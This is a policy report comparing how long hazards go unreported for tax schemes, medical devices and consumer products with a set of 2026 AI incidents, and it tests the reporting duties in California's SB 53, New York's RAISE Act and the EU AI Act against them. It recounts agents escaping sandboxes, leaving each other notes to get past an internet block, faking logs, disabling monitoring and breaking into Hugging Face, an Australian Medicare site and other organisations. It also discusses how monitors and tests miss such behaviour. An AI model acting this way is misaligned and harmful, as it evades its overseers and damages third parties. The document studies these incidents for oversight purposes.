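| --- | --- | --- |
| IRS notice | December 2016 | 2016 |
| Court rejects the notice | 2022 | March 2022 |
| Proposed regulation | December 2022 | 2023 |
| Public comments | 26 | Over 100 |
| Final regulation | October 2024 | January 2025 |

Courts have since disagreed about the micro-captive regulation. The Tennessee court that threw out the notice in 2022 upheld the regulation in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Win in Micro-Captive Insurance Case Not End of Legal Road* (2026). In April 2026 a Texas court struck down part of it. Bloomberg Tax's *U.S. District Court Vacates IRS Listed Transaction Rule for Micro-Captive Insurance Arrangements* (2026) explains that the IRS had no evidence that most of the arrangements it listed avoided tax. The court let the IRS keep treating some micro-captives as "transactions of interest", the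 label it uses when it hasn't yet decided whether a deal avoids tax. Another Texas court upheld that label in June, according to Captive International's *IRS micro-captive ‘transaction of interest’ rules upheld in Ryan LLC case* (2026).

The Texas ruling illustrates the case for public comment, since listing a deal does more than warn people about it. Failing to disclose a listed transaction carries a penalty of $100,000 for an individual or $200,000 for a company, compared with $10,000 or $50,000 for other reportable transactions, according to the law firm Flaster Greenberg. An adviser told Accounting Today that some accountants won't prepare a tax return that includes a listed transaction. If many micro-captives are ordinary insurance, their owners should have a chance to say so before the IRS lists them. But comment doesn't guarantee a better rule. The IRS received over 100 comments on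 micro-captives and still published a listing that the court found the agency couldn't support.

The effective delay is shorter than 22 months, because a proposed regulation already identifies the scheme the IRS considers abusive. Parker Tax Publishing's *District Court Rejects Challenge to Proposed Regs for Listed Transactions* (2025) describes a case in which a court dismissed an attempt to block such a proposal before it became final. The IRS can therefore warn the public at the start of the process, perhaps almost as quickly as UK ministers, who responded to the property loss scheme in eight days.

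The comment period delays the duty to disclose, and some tax can be permanently lost in the meantime. The IRS normally has three years after a return is filed to claim more tax. If a taxpayer fails to disclose a listed transaction, that period stays open, but only if it hadn't already ended when the IRS listed the transaction. For an investor who filed a return in April 2021, a valid listing in December 2022 would have been in time, but by October 2024 the three years had passed.

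### Warning people before the finding is final

A regulator can also warn the public before it finishes investigating. The FDA began issuing "early alerts" for five groups of medical devices in November 2024. It extended them to all devices in September 2025, according to Gonzalez and Walsh's *How Early is Too Early?* (2025). In an alert, the FDA tells the public that a firm is removing or correcting a device that may be dangerous. According to the FDA's *What is an Early Alert?*, the agency can issue one before deciding whether the firm's action is legally a recall.

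Without an early alert, months can pass between a firm's letter to customers and the FDA's recall notice, according to MedTech Dive. In 2024 the FDA took an average of 32 working days from the start of a recall to classify it as class I. One early alert in GAO's audit came out after three working days, almost six weeks sooner than that average.

A completely false alarm is unlikely, because the firm has usually decided to act before the FDA alerts the public, but the FDA could still overstate the danger. The law firm Akin Gump, in *FDA Announces Plan to Speed Up Public Notification*, questioned how the agency could tell that a correction would become a class I recall before evaluating the firm's evidence. The FDA issued 17 alerts during the pilot, according to OR Manager, and declared it a success. A better test would be how many of the 17 actions turned out to be less serious than the alerts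 suggested.

The CPSC's equivalent is a "unilateral press release", which warns people about a product when staff have made a preliminary determination but the firm can't or won't agree to a recall. The agency issued four between October 2019 and GAO's audit in November 2020, after only two in the previous decade. It must still follow section 6(b), so the firm normally gets 15 days' notice. Three of the four commissioners supported these warnings. The other worried that the CPSC could use them to embarrass firms or pressure them in negotiations. Some pressure is useful because ordering a recall takes so long, but a firm might also agree to recall a harmless product just to avoid the publicity.

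Public complaint databases can give the earliest warning, because people can read a complaint before officials have investigated it. Congress created the CPSC's database, SaferProducts.gov, in a 2008 law. But a parent has to think to look there, and the number of complaints doesn't measure risk. Reports can also come too late, as nearly all the reports about the Philips foam in the FDA's database did. These databases are probably more useful to journalists and researchers, who can look for patterns, than to someone choosing a crib.

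How sure a regulator should be before it warns people depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, B the harm that an early warning prevents if it is, and C the harm that the warning causes if it isn't. Warning early is better when

pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (B + C).

Suppose an early warning about an infusion pump would prevent four serious injuries if the pump is faulty, but lead to one if it isn't, because a patient stops a treatment that was working. The FDA should then warn once it thinks a fault is 20% likely. If a false alarm would lead to 12 injuries, the FDA should wait until it is 75% sure. The threshold should be much lower for a toy, because a false alarm costs the firm money but hardly harms the child. A federal judge reasoned similarly in 1982, when the toy company Danara tried to stop the CPSC from warning that four of its products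 could choke babies. Four infant deaths had already involved similar toys, and the judge decided that the public's interest in the warning outweighed the company's interest in delaying it.

The CPSC's records from 2016 to 2019 give a rough estimate of p when a case opens. Of 1,000 active investigations of product defects, 131 led to voluntary corrective action. If the agency had named every product at the start, up to 87% of the warnings might have been false alarms. The real share would be lower, because some of the other investigations were still open and some dangerous products never led to an agreement. Even so, people might stop paying attention if most warnings were false alarms. By the time staff make a preliminary determination, they have ruled out many of the harmless products, so a warning at that point is much more likely to be right.

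An outdated warning also does more harm the longer it stays up. The FDA is supposed to close a recall within three months of the firm finishing its work, but it missed that goal for 74% of the recalls it closed. For class I recalls, it took 263 working days on average. A trade association told GAO that patients may choose a less effective treatment because a device's recall is still open, even though the manufacturer has fixed the fault.

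## How long risky AI capabilities and incidents go unnoticed

An AI model can do harm while its developer is still testing it, unlike a breathing machine, whose foam can hurt patients only after the machine reaches them. In the spring and summer of 2026, models from several companies broke into other organisations' computer systems during training or tests, and most of the known break-ins went unnoticed for weeks or months. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind the most serious break-in, so measuring the delay from first sale would leave that case out.

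### Two clocks

For an AI model, t₀ should therefore be the first use by anyone, including the developer's own staff. CyberScoop reports that only a small number of OpenAI employees used the model that did most of the damage in July. Training can also count as use, because developers now train many models as agents that carry out tasks with software tools. An agent in training can reach real systems if its environment is not fully isolated.

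The **capability clock** runs from a model's first use until someone discovers that it can do something dangerous. The **incident clock** runs from an incident, such as a break-in, until people learn about it. Suppose a developer finds 10 days after a model's first use that it can break into websites. The model breaks into one on day 20, and staff learn of the break-in from the log on day 110. The capability clock ran for 10 days and the incident clock for 90.

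For other products, the delay is defined as ending only when a regulator publishes a notice. Companies, victims and journalists revealed most of the 2026 incidents, so the dates below are instead for the first public statement by anyone.

OpenAI's research model gives a rough example of the capability clock. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, used a conference talk by OpenAI to date the main events. On 11 June, OpenAI began to train a "highly persistent" experimental model, which seems to be the one that later caused the damage. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents took administrator control of a server in the company's research environment on 26 June. A security alert the next day led staff to the test the agents were taking, but the staff let it continue. The agents then overloaded the server, which failed late on 4 July. Staff investigated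 on 5 July and found the takeover.

If the delay ended there, it lasted 24 days, and it ended because of a server failure rather than a test result. But the managers responsible for incidents hadn't understood how much the agents were working together, so OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Four days later, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. On 20 July, 39 days after training began, OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in.

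### Why a test can miss a capability

A test measures a model together with its instructions, its tools and the number of attempts it gets. Suppose a break-in takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 70% of the time. It completes all ten in 2.8% of attempts, so there is a 56% chance that all 20 attempts in a test fail. Suppose someone later adds a tool that lets the model check its work, which raises its success rate on each step to 90%. It then completes the break-in in 35% of attempts, and a test with 20 attempts would almost certainly reveal the capability, although the model hasn't changed.

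On 8 May 2026, during OpenAI's training runs, an agent tried to get around a block on internet access and failed. Over the following days, agents began leaving notes for each other on a shared server, and by 26 May some of them had got past the block, partly with the help of those notes. A test of one agent working alone could easily have missed this. The agents may also have become more skilled, since training continued during this period.

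A model's instructions also affect whether testers notice a dangerous capability. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the surrounding computer systems during a test of hacking skills. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This rate measures propensity (how often a model does something) rather than capability (whether it can), but testers usually have to see a behaviour before they know that a model is capable of it. If the rate were 10% in a bare setup and 0.1% in the usual one, testers would have a 61% chance of seeing no attacks in 500 runs of the usual setup. Developers therefore turn off some safeguards when they test for dangerous skills, which also makes the tests more dangerous.

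A capability can also go unnoticed when people look only at a test score. OpenAI's test was supposed to measure whether a model could find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software. Some agents looked for the answers online instead, and broke into Hugging Face because they thought it might have them. The score doesn't show how a model got a correct answer, so someone has to read the record of what the model did.

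Outsiders may also find a capability after release. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and Blair-Stanek and colleagues published the new tax strategy they got from it in 2025, at least three months later. A general test of the model would probably not have covered tax loopholes.

### The GPT-6 Astra sequence

OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that it had rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its own framework for dangerous capabilities. This was two days before it began releasing the model to the public, on 3 September.

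The delay was longer when counted from first use inside the company. According to OpenAI's technical report, a model from the same family as Astra, but with different later training, was already being tested on 19 July. That model's agents regained administrator access to OpenAI's systems that day. The Critical rating came 44 days later, although OpenAI had said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out that rating. Astra itself could have been first used before or after 19 July, so the exact delay for Astra isn't known.

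A rating before release gives customers and security teams time to prepare, but it doesn't help anyone the model harms during testing or prove that the testers found everything.

### The incidents of 2026

The dates for OpenAI and Anthropic in the table come mainly from the companies' own accounts. For the Medicare case, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* adds dates from emails and text messages that the Australian government released. The dates for Google and Meta come from news reports.

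| Incident | Event | Who noticed first | Developer knew | Affected party told | First public statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics | 18 June in the US, 19 June in Australia | OpenAI | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Anthropic | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
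| Google: three companies | May | Irregular, which ran the tests | End of July | Date missing | 18 September |
| Meta | Date missing | Probably Irregular | Probably late July | Date missing | By 19 September |

An OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got into non-public files on an Australian Medicare statistics website when it couldn't find the figures. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, during a review it started after the Hugging Face break-in, and found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records. The same review found activity at three other Australian health and crime statistics bodies, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), though some of the material there appears to have been public.

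Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the most commonly quoted delay, which is counted from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone, the delay is 83 days. About 54 days passed before OpenAI had documented the breach on 12 August, and another 29 passed before it emailed the agency. OpenAI's staff may have known about the breach before 12 August, so at least 29 days passed between their learning of it and the email.

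The email went to a public inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, checked once a day. Staff read it almost 36 hours after it arrived and took the website offline on 15 September. By 18 September, the agency's security chief was planning to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The prime minister told the public about the breach less than two weeks before a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI therefore wasn't responsible for all of the roughly 14 weeks between the breach and the announcement.

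The Hugging Face break-in was noticed fastest, because the victim was monitoring its own systems. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), five days after it began, without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about something else led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They contacted Hugging Face about the credentials on 20 July, and the two companies realised they were probably looking at the same event. OpenAI made its public statement five days after Hugging Face's, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

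It is uncertain when Hugging Face first noticed the attack. In its own post, it said it detected the attack "earlier this week", which means 13 July or later. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on 13 July, Hugging Face would have detected it on about 11 July.

OpenAI could have known much sooner that such a break-in was possible. Around 26 May, 46 days before it began, one of the company's teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI admits that some of these early signs could have led to a faster response.

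**Anthropic, Google and Meta.** These break-ins happened in tests that involved Irregular, an Israeli company that checks the security of AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude was told it had no internet access, but had it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Claude then attacked real organisations as if they were part of the exercise. Anthropic began to search its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest was in April, so it had gone unnoticed for between 85 and 114 days. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

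In one incident, Claude uploaded a harmful software package to a public library, and the library's security systems removed it after about an hour. Other people had seen part of the incident but didn't know what caused it, because only Anthropic's records showed where the package came from.

Google's model Gemini broke into three companies in May. The cybersecurity firm Irregular told Google at the end of July, but the public learned of the break-ins only when *The Wall Street Journal* reported them in September. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google told the Guardian it hadn't needed to announce the break-ins because they did no damage. Google says it made sure the three companies knew, and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that it also notified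 the authorities. We don't have the dates of those notices, so we can't tell how long the companies waited.

Less is known about Meta's case. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) notes that Meta had already disclosed a similar incident, which Meta said didn't involve an escape from a secure test environment or an advanced attack. Irregular says it told all the affected developers in late July, but the lag can't be calculated without the date of the incident.

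### A selected sample

These cases can't show how long a typical AI incident goes unnoticed. Anthropic and OpenAI found their incidents by searching old records after the Hugging Face break-in, so the length of each delay depends mostly on when they searched. If Anthropic had searched in October instead of July, its delays would have been about three months longer, even with the same everyday monitoring.

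The sample also leaves out incidents nobody has looked for. Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and the search would have missed any other kind of problem. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI is now reviewing its tests back to November 2025. An incident from 1 November 2025 found on the day of the Sydney hearing would have gone unnoticed for 339 days, far longer than any delay in the table. Right truncation therefore affects AI incidents as it affects drug withdrawals.

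The public doesn't hear about some incidents because a company decided not to publish them. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* describes a German wiki site that OpenAI's agents took over in the spring. OpenAI's officials knew about it, but the public learned of it only when Reuters reported it in early September. OpenAI said it hadn't considered the episode a security incident.

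On 16 September OpenAI published six other cases alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, its new voluntary policy. One dated from October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, so it became public about 11 months later. OpenAI warns that the six reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs. It aims to publish simple cases within 6 business days and those needing slightly more investigation within 12, but complex cases have no fixed deadline, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases include those that affect other organisations, such as the Medicare breach, which wasn't among the six. The framework may therefore make minor cases public faster than serious ones.

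Public databases of AI incidents have the same gaps when they rely on published reports. Their entry dates can also differ from the dates when incidents happened or were disclosed. The entry titled *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), in a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, is dated 1 September, but it covers events that began in April and that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. Treating the entry date as the date of discovery would overstate the delay by 39 days, and treating it as the date of the incident would hide the delay entirely.

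To measure delay, a database would need separate fields for the dates of the event, the developer's discovery, the notice to the victim, the first public statement and the database entry. If an exact date is unknown, the database should record a range, such as "1 to 30 April", instead of a guess. It should also list each break-in separately, because the single OECD entry covers three.

### What a delay means when models improve quickly

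One common measure of AI progress is the length of task that a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Suppose this length doubles every four months, which is close to what the UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026. The number of doublings during a delay of D days is

D / 122,

because four months are about 122 days. The 993 days that penalised consumer product firms took to report would span about eight doublings. If the best models could do one-hour tasks when the delay began, they could do tasks of around 280 hours when it ended, or about seven working weeks. The 83 days in the Medicare case span about 0.7 doublings, so task length would grow by about 60%.

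The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If it were seven months, task length would grow about 25-fold in 993 days. The trend could also slow down during that time.

Harm would not necessarily grow 280-fold, because it also depends on who uses a model, what the model can reach and how well others defend themselves. A model that can work for seven weeks without help could be used for bookkeeping or for hacking hospitals. The growth is also in the newest models. A model that someone should have reported 993 days ago hasn't improved by itself, though better tools may have made it more capable.

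A warning about an AI model can go out of date sooner than one about a household product. A notice about a bottle warmer is still useful after 993 days because people still have the same warmer in their kitchens. After that long, few people might still be using the AI model, and safeguards designed for it might not work on its successors.

Even a short delay can let the same mistake happen again elsewhere. Irregular's tests accidentally gave internet access to Claude in April and to Gemini in May. If someone had noticed the April incident within a week and Irregular had checked its other tests, the break-ins at Google's three companies might not have happened.

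### How far the comparison with products goes

Like other manufacturers, AI developers hold most of the evidence. The victims in Anthropic's case hadn't noticed the break-ins, and Services Australia learned of its own break-in from an email. Developers also have similar reasons to keep quiet, since an announcement can bring lawsuits, bad publicity and new rules.

When a warmer's thermostat sticks, the warmer is defective, but it's harder to say what is defective in an AI incident. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to a failure of the test setup than of the model, because the instructions wrongly said Claude had no internet access, which led it to assume that the real systems it reached were part of the exercise. But the model also mattered, since one of the three models kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real, while another stopped. Fixing the test setup wouldn't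 change how a model behaves in another faulty setup.

A dangerous AI capability can also be useful. The skill that lets a model find a weakness in someone else's software can help the owner repair it. A regulator can recall a warmer whose thermostat sticks because nobody wants that defect. With an AI model, it may be better to restrict who can use the skill.

Monitoring should be much easier for AI than for household goods, because a developer can record everything a model does in a test, while a company that makes bottle warmers can't watch how each one is used. Anthropic needed about a day to find three incidents, the oldest of which had happened at least three months earlier. Hugging Face used AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, and finished in hours work that it says would usually take days. Safety filters on the first commercial models it tried blocked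 the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it switched to a model it could run on its own computers.

Records reveal incidents only if someone reads them, and incidents are rare. Anthropic found six relevant runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. An automatic monitor that caught all six and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others would produce about 141 false alarms. At ten minutes each, one person could check them in three working days. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. At the same error rate, one billion runs would produce a million false alarms, which would take one person more than 80 working years to check. A developer on that scale needs a far more accurate monitor or has to check only the most serious alarms.

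OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare breach and alerted staff at once. The company has already studied that breach, though, and it is harder to make the same claim about the next one. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that, in the week before the Sydney hearing, OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another break-in within 48 hours. This is some early evidence for OpenAI's claim, but it is only one case, and the company was under intense public pressure at the time.

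A developer can also withdraw a model much faster than a manufacturer can recall a product, if the model runs only on computers the developer controls. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had shut down what it believed were all the workloads using the research model's family by 23 July, three days after it connected its agents with Hugging Face. It found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July. By contrast, manufacturers in the Kids In Danger sample had corrected only 22% of the recalled products in people's homes.

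This advantage disappears when a developer publishes a model's weights, the files needed to run it. People can copy the files to their own computers, where the developer can't see what the model does or switch it off. The copies also don't wear out, as recalled products such as bottle warmers eventually do.

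## Reporting duties for AI developers, tested on the 2026 incidents

California's SB 53 had been in force for just over six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A state official later said that OpenAI had not been required to report the break-in. New York and the EU have similar laws, some with shorter deadlines, but a deadline starts only once an incident meets the law's definition and the developer has discovered it. In the 2026 incidents, those two conditions mattered much more than the length of the deadline.

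### What the laws require

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone copies, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
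- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to elicit such deception

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The risk must come from the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. These definitions leave a gap, because if a foreign government stole a model's weights, the first item wouldn't require a report until someone got hurt.

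New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law and gave the state's Department of Financial Services power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two laws still differ on the reporting deadline, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives as 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

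The EU AI Act has separate incident-reporting rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for the largest general-purpose models. Providers of these general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets the deadlines in days.

In 2026 the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk AI systems through a law known as the Omnibus. The National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The duty to report incidents involving these systems probably has little effect before then, because the postponed rules define which systems are high-risk. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the AI Act's original timetable let the European Commission fine their providers from August 2026.

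| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU, high-risk systems | EU, largest general-purpose models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers, sometimes deployers | Providers |
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Critical safety incidents, much as in California | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | The same harms; the Code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches |
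| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Under the Code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the incident |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour duty, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services | National authority | EU AI Office |
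| What becomes public | Anonymised yearly totals | A yearly report | No fixed rule | No fixed rule |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Set by member states | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of these laws sets a deadline for telling the public which model was involved. In California, incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. If a developer discovers an incident on 2 January 2027 and reports it by 17 January, the public may first see it as part of a total in January 2028. That total won't name the model, so it isn't public notice in the sense used for recalls and listed tax schemes. SB 53 can therefore shorten the wait for a report, but it doesn't end the notice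 lag.

The required report is also short. It gives the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The New York wording that IRMI quotes lists the same four items. Neither list includes the date the developer discovered the incident, so officials can't tell from the form whether a delay came from poor monitoring or slow reporting.

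California's maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue for any company that faces it. The penalty applies to "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the penalty section doesn't cover them.

### Did OpenAI and Anthropic have to report?

**Hugging Face.** Nobody died or was injured, so the first and third kinds of incident don't apply. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and escaped OpenAI's control. This matches the conduct described in the definition of catastrophic risk, but the known damage was far below $1 billion. Deception is the only remaining kind of incident. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.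 KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

That exclusion may be narrower than it sounds. It covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. In late August, after Snow had testified, METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer. OpenAI still may not have had to report the incident, because deception must be reported only if it also shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the law doesn't explain how to judge that.

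The RAISE Act wasn't in force, and would probably have led to the same result. The EU Code is more promising, since it lists cyberattacks among the breaches that providers must report within five days. But the AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, so a provider could argue that a break-in with little damage doesn't count. The EU rules apply to providers of models on the European market, but the most capable model in the attack was an internal prototype. OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, so the duty to report might depend on whether that version was on sale in Europe.

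SB 53 didn't require a report on the Medicare statistics website incident because nobody was injured and the known harm was far too small to count as catastrophic. OpenAI could make the same argument under the EU rules, and the victim was in Australia, outside the EU.

SB 53 didn't cover Anthropic's three break-ins either. Claude believed it was taking part in an exercise, so it's hard to call its behaviour deception of Anthropic. No one was hurt, and the damage was small.

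The table counts each deadline as if all three laws had applied, starting from the date the developer is known to have linked its model to the break-in.

| Incident | Developer knew | SB 53 deadline | RAISE deadline | Code, five days | Victim told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 20 July | 4 August | 23 July | 25 July | 20 July |
| Medicare | By 12 August | 27 August | 15 August | 17 August | 10 September |
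| Anthropic | 24 July | 8 August | 27 July | 29 July | 27 July |

The deadlines would have made a difference only in the Medicare case, where the report would have been due 14 days before OpenAI's email under California's rule and 26 days before it under New York's. But the report would have gone to an American state office. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't mention victims or foreign governments. Services Australia would have depended on federal officials in Washington to forward the report.

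Anthropic took no more than three days to notify the organisations it could reach, so a reporting deadline would have saved them almost no time. Most of the delay came before Anthropic reviewed its test logs, and no reporting deadline would have started before then. According to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Kyla Guru, who manages Anthropic's cyber threats policy, told the August hearing that the company reviewed the logs because of what had happened at OpenAI.

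### What counts as discovery

SB 53 doesn't define "discovering" an incident. The CPSC treats a company as knowing whatever a reasonable investigation would have found. Without a similar rule, an AI developer could argue that the 15 days to report start only when its managers understand what happened, and poor monitoring would then postpone the deadline.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. If the law had also required developers to report when a model gets past their internal controls, the deadline would have depended on which sign counted as discovery.

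| What OpenAI's staff saw | Date | Due in 15 days | Due in 72 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | About 26 May | 10 June | 29 May |
| Security alert about the server takeover | 27 June | 12 July | 30 June |
| Takeover found after the server failed | 5 July | 20 July | 8 July |
| Link to Hugging Face | 20 July | 4 August | 23 July |

The break-in began on 11 July. If discovery meant finding the takeover, a 15-day deadline would have expired a week after the attack ended. A 72-hour deadline would have given officials three days to read the report, grasp the danger better than OpenAI's managers had, and persuade the company to stop testing, which probably wasn't enough time. A report on 29 May would have given them six weeks to do so.

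OpenAI has asked California to widen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would probably cover all three incidents. It wouldn't cover the June takeover, because the server belonged to OpenAI, though the company separately called for stronger protection of developers' own controls. The proposal's emphasis on monitoring is sensible because most of the delay came before discovery.

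### California's lawsuit and the federal position

California has used older laws to act against OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in August 2026 and served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, he sued the company for unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices, so the state could still rely on SB 53 indirectly.

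The lawsuit also suggests how many incidents had gone unreported. OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Not all of these were cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the state's claims. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

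Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That points to a problem for any reporting duty, because a company that looks for incidents and publishes them gives prosecutors more evidence than one that doesn't look. The complaint also cites OpenAI's October report that agents deployed inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Since that apparently happened in ordinary use, it may come closer than the Hugging Face hack to meeting SB 53's deception trigger.

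Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported that case to the state, or whether any developer has filed an SB 53 report at all. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticised the law for having no systematic check on compliance, which leaves enforcement to news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In 2026, enforcement largely did depend on these. SB 1047, the earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, who has an obvious interest in defending it, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

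Federal law imposes no comparable duty. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, but CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes its standards as voluntary. The same report says Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. A federal law could override SB 53. SB 53 also allows California to accept reports made under federal rules that are at least as strict, so developers would not have to report the same incident twice.

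### Rules that apply before an incident

A duty to report dangerous capabilities could provide a warning before a model breaks into anything. SB 53 partly imposes such a duty. A large developer must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk before or when it releases a new frontier model. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months.

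The release document resembles disclosure at launch, but it comes late if t₀ is the first internal use. A model from GPT-6 Astra's family was already in testing on 19 July, and OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 46 days later. The document is never due for a prototype that the developer doesn't release.

Internal-use summaries can cover such a prototype, but a quarterly schedule is slow. If OpenAI's summaries were due on 30 June and 30 September, it could have waited 87 days to report what its staff learned on 5 July about the server takeover. Under a five-day deadline like the UK's for tax schemes, it would have had to tell the state by 10 July, the day before the break-in. SB 53 also lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule. It requires summaries only of the assessments a developer makes, so they won't include a danger that nobody has assessed.

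Developers also have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as dangerous, and one that sets its thresholds high will have less to disclose. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and large ones must follow the framework they publish. But the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

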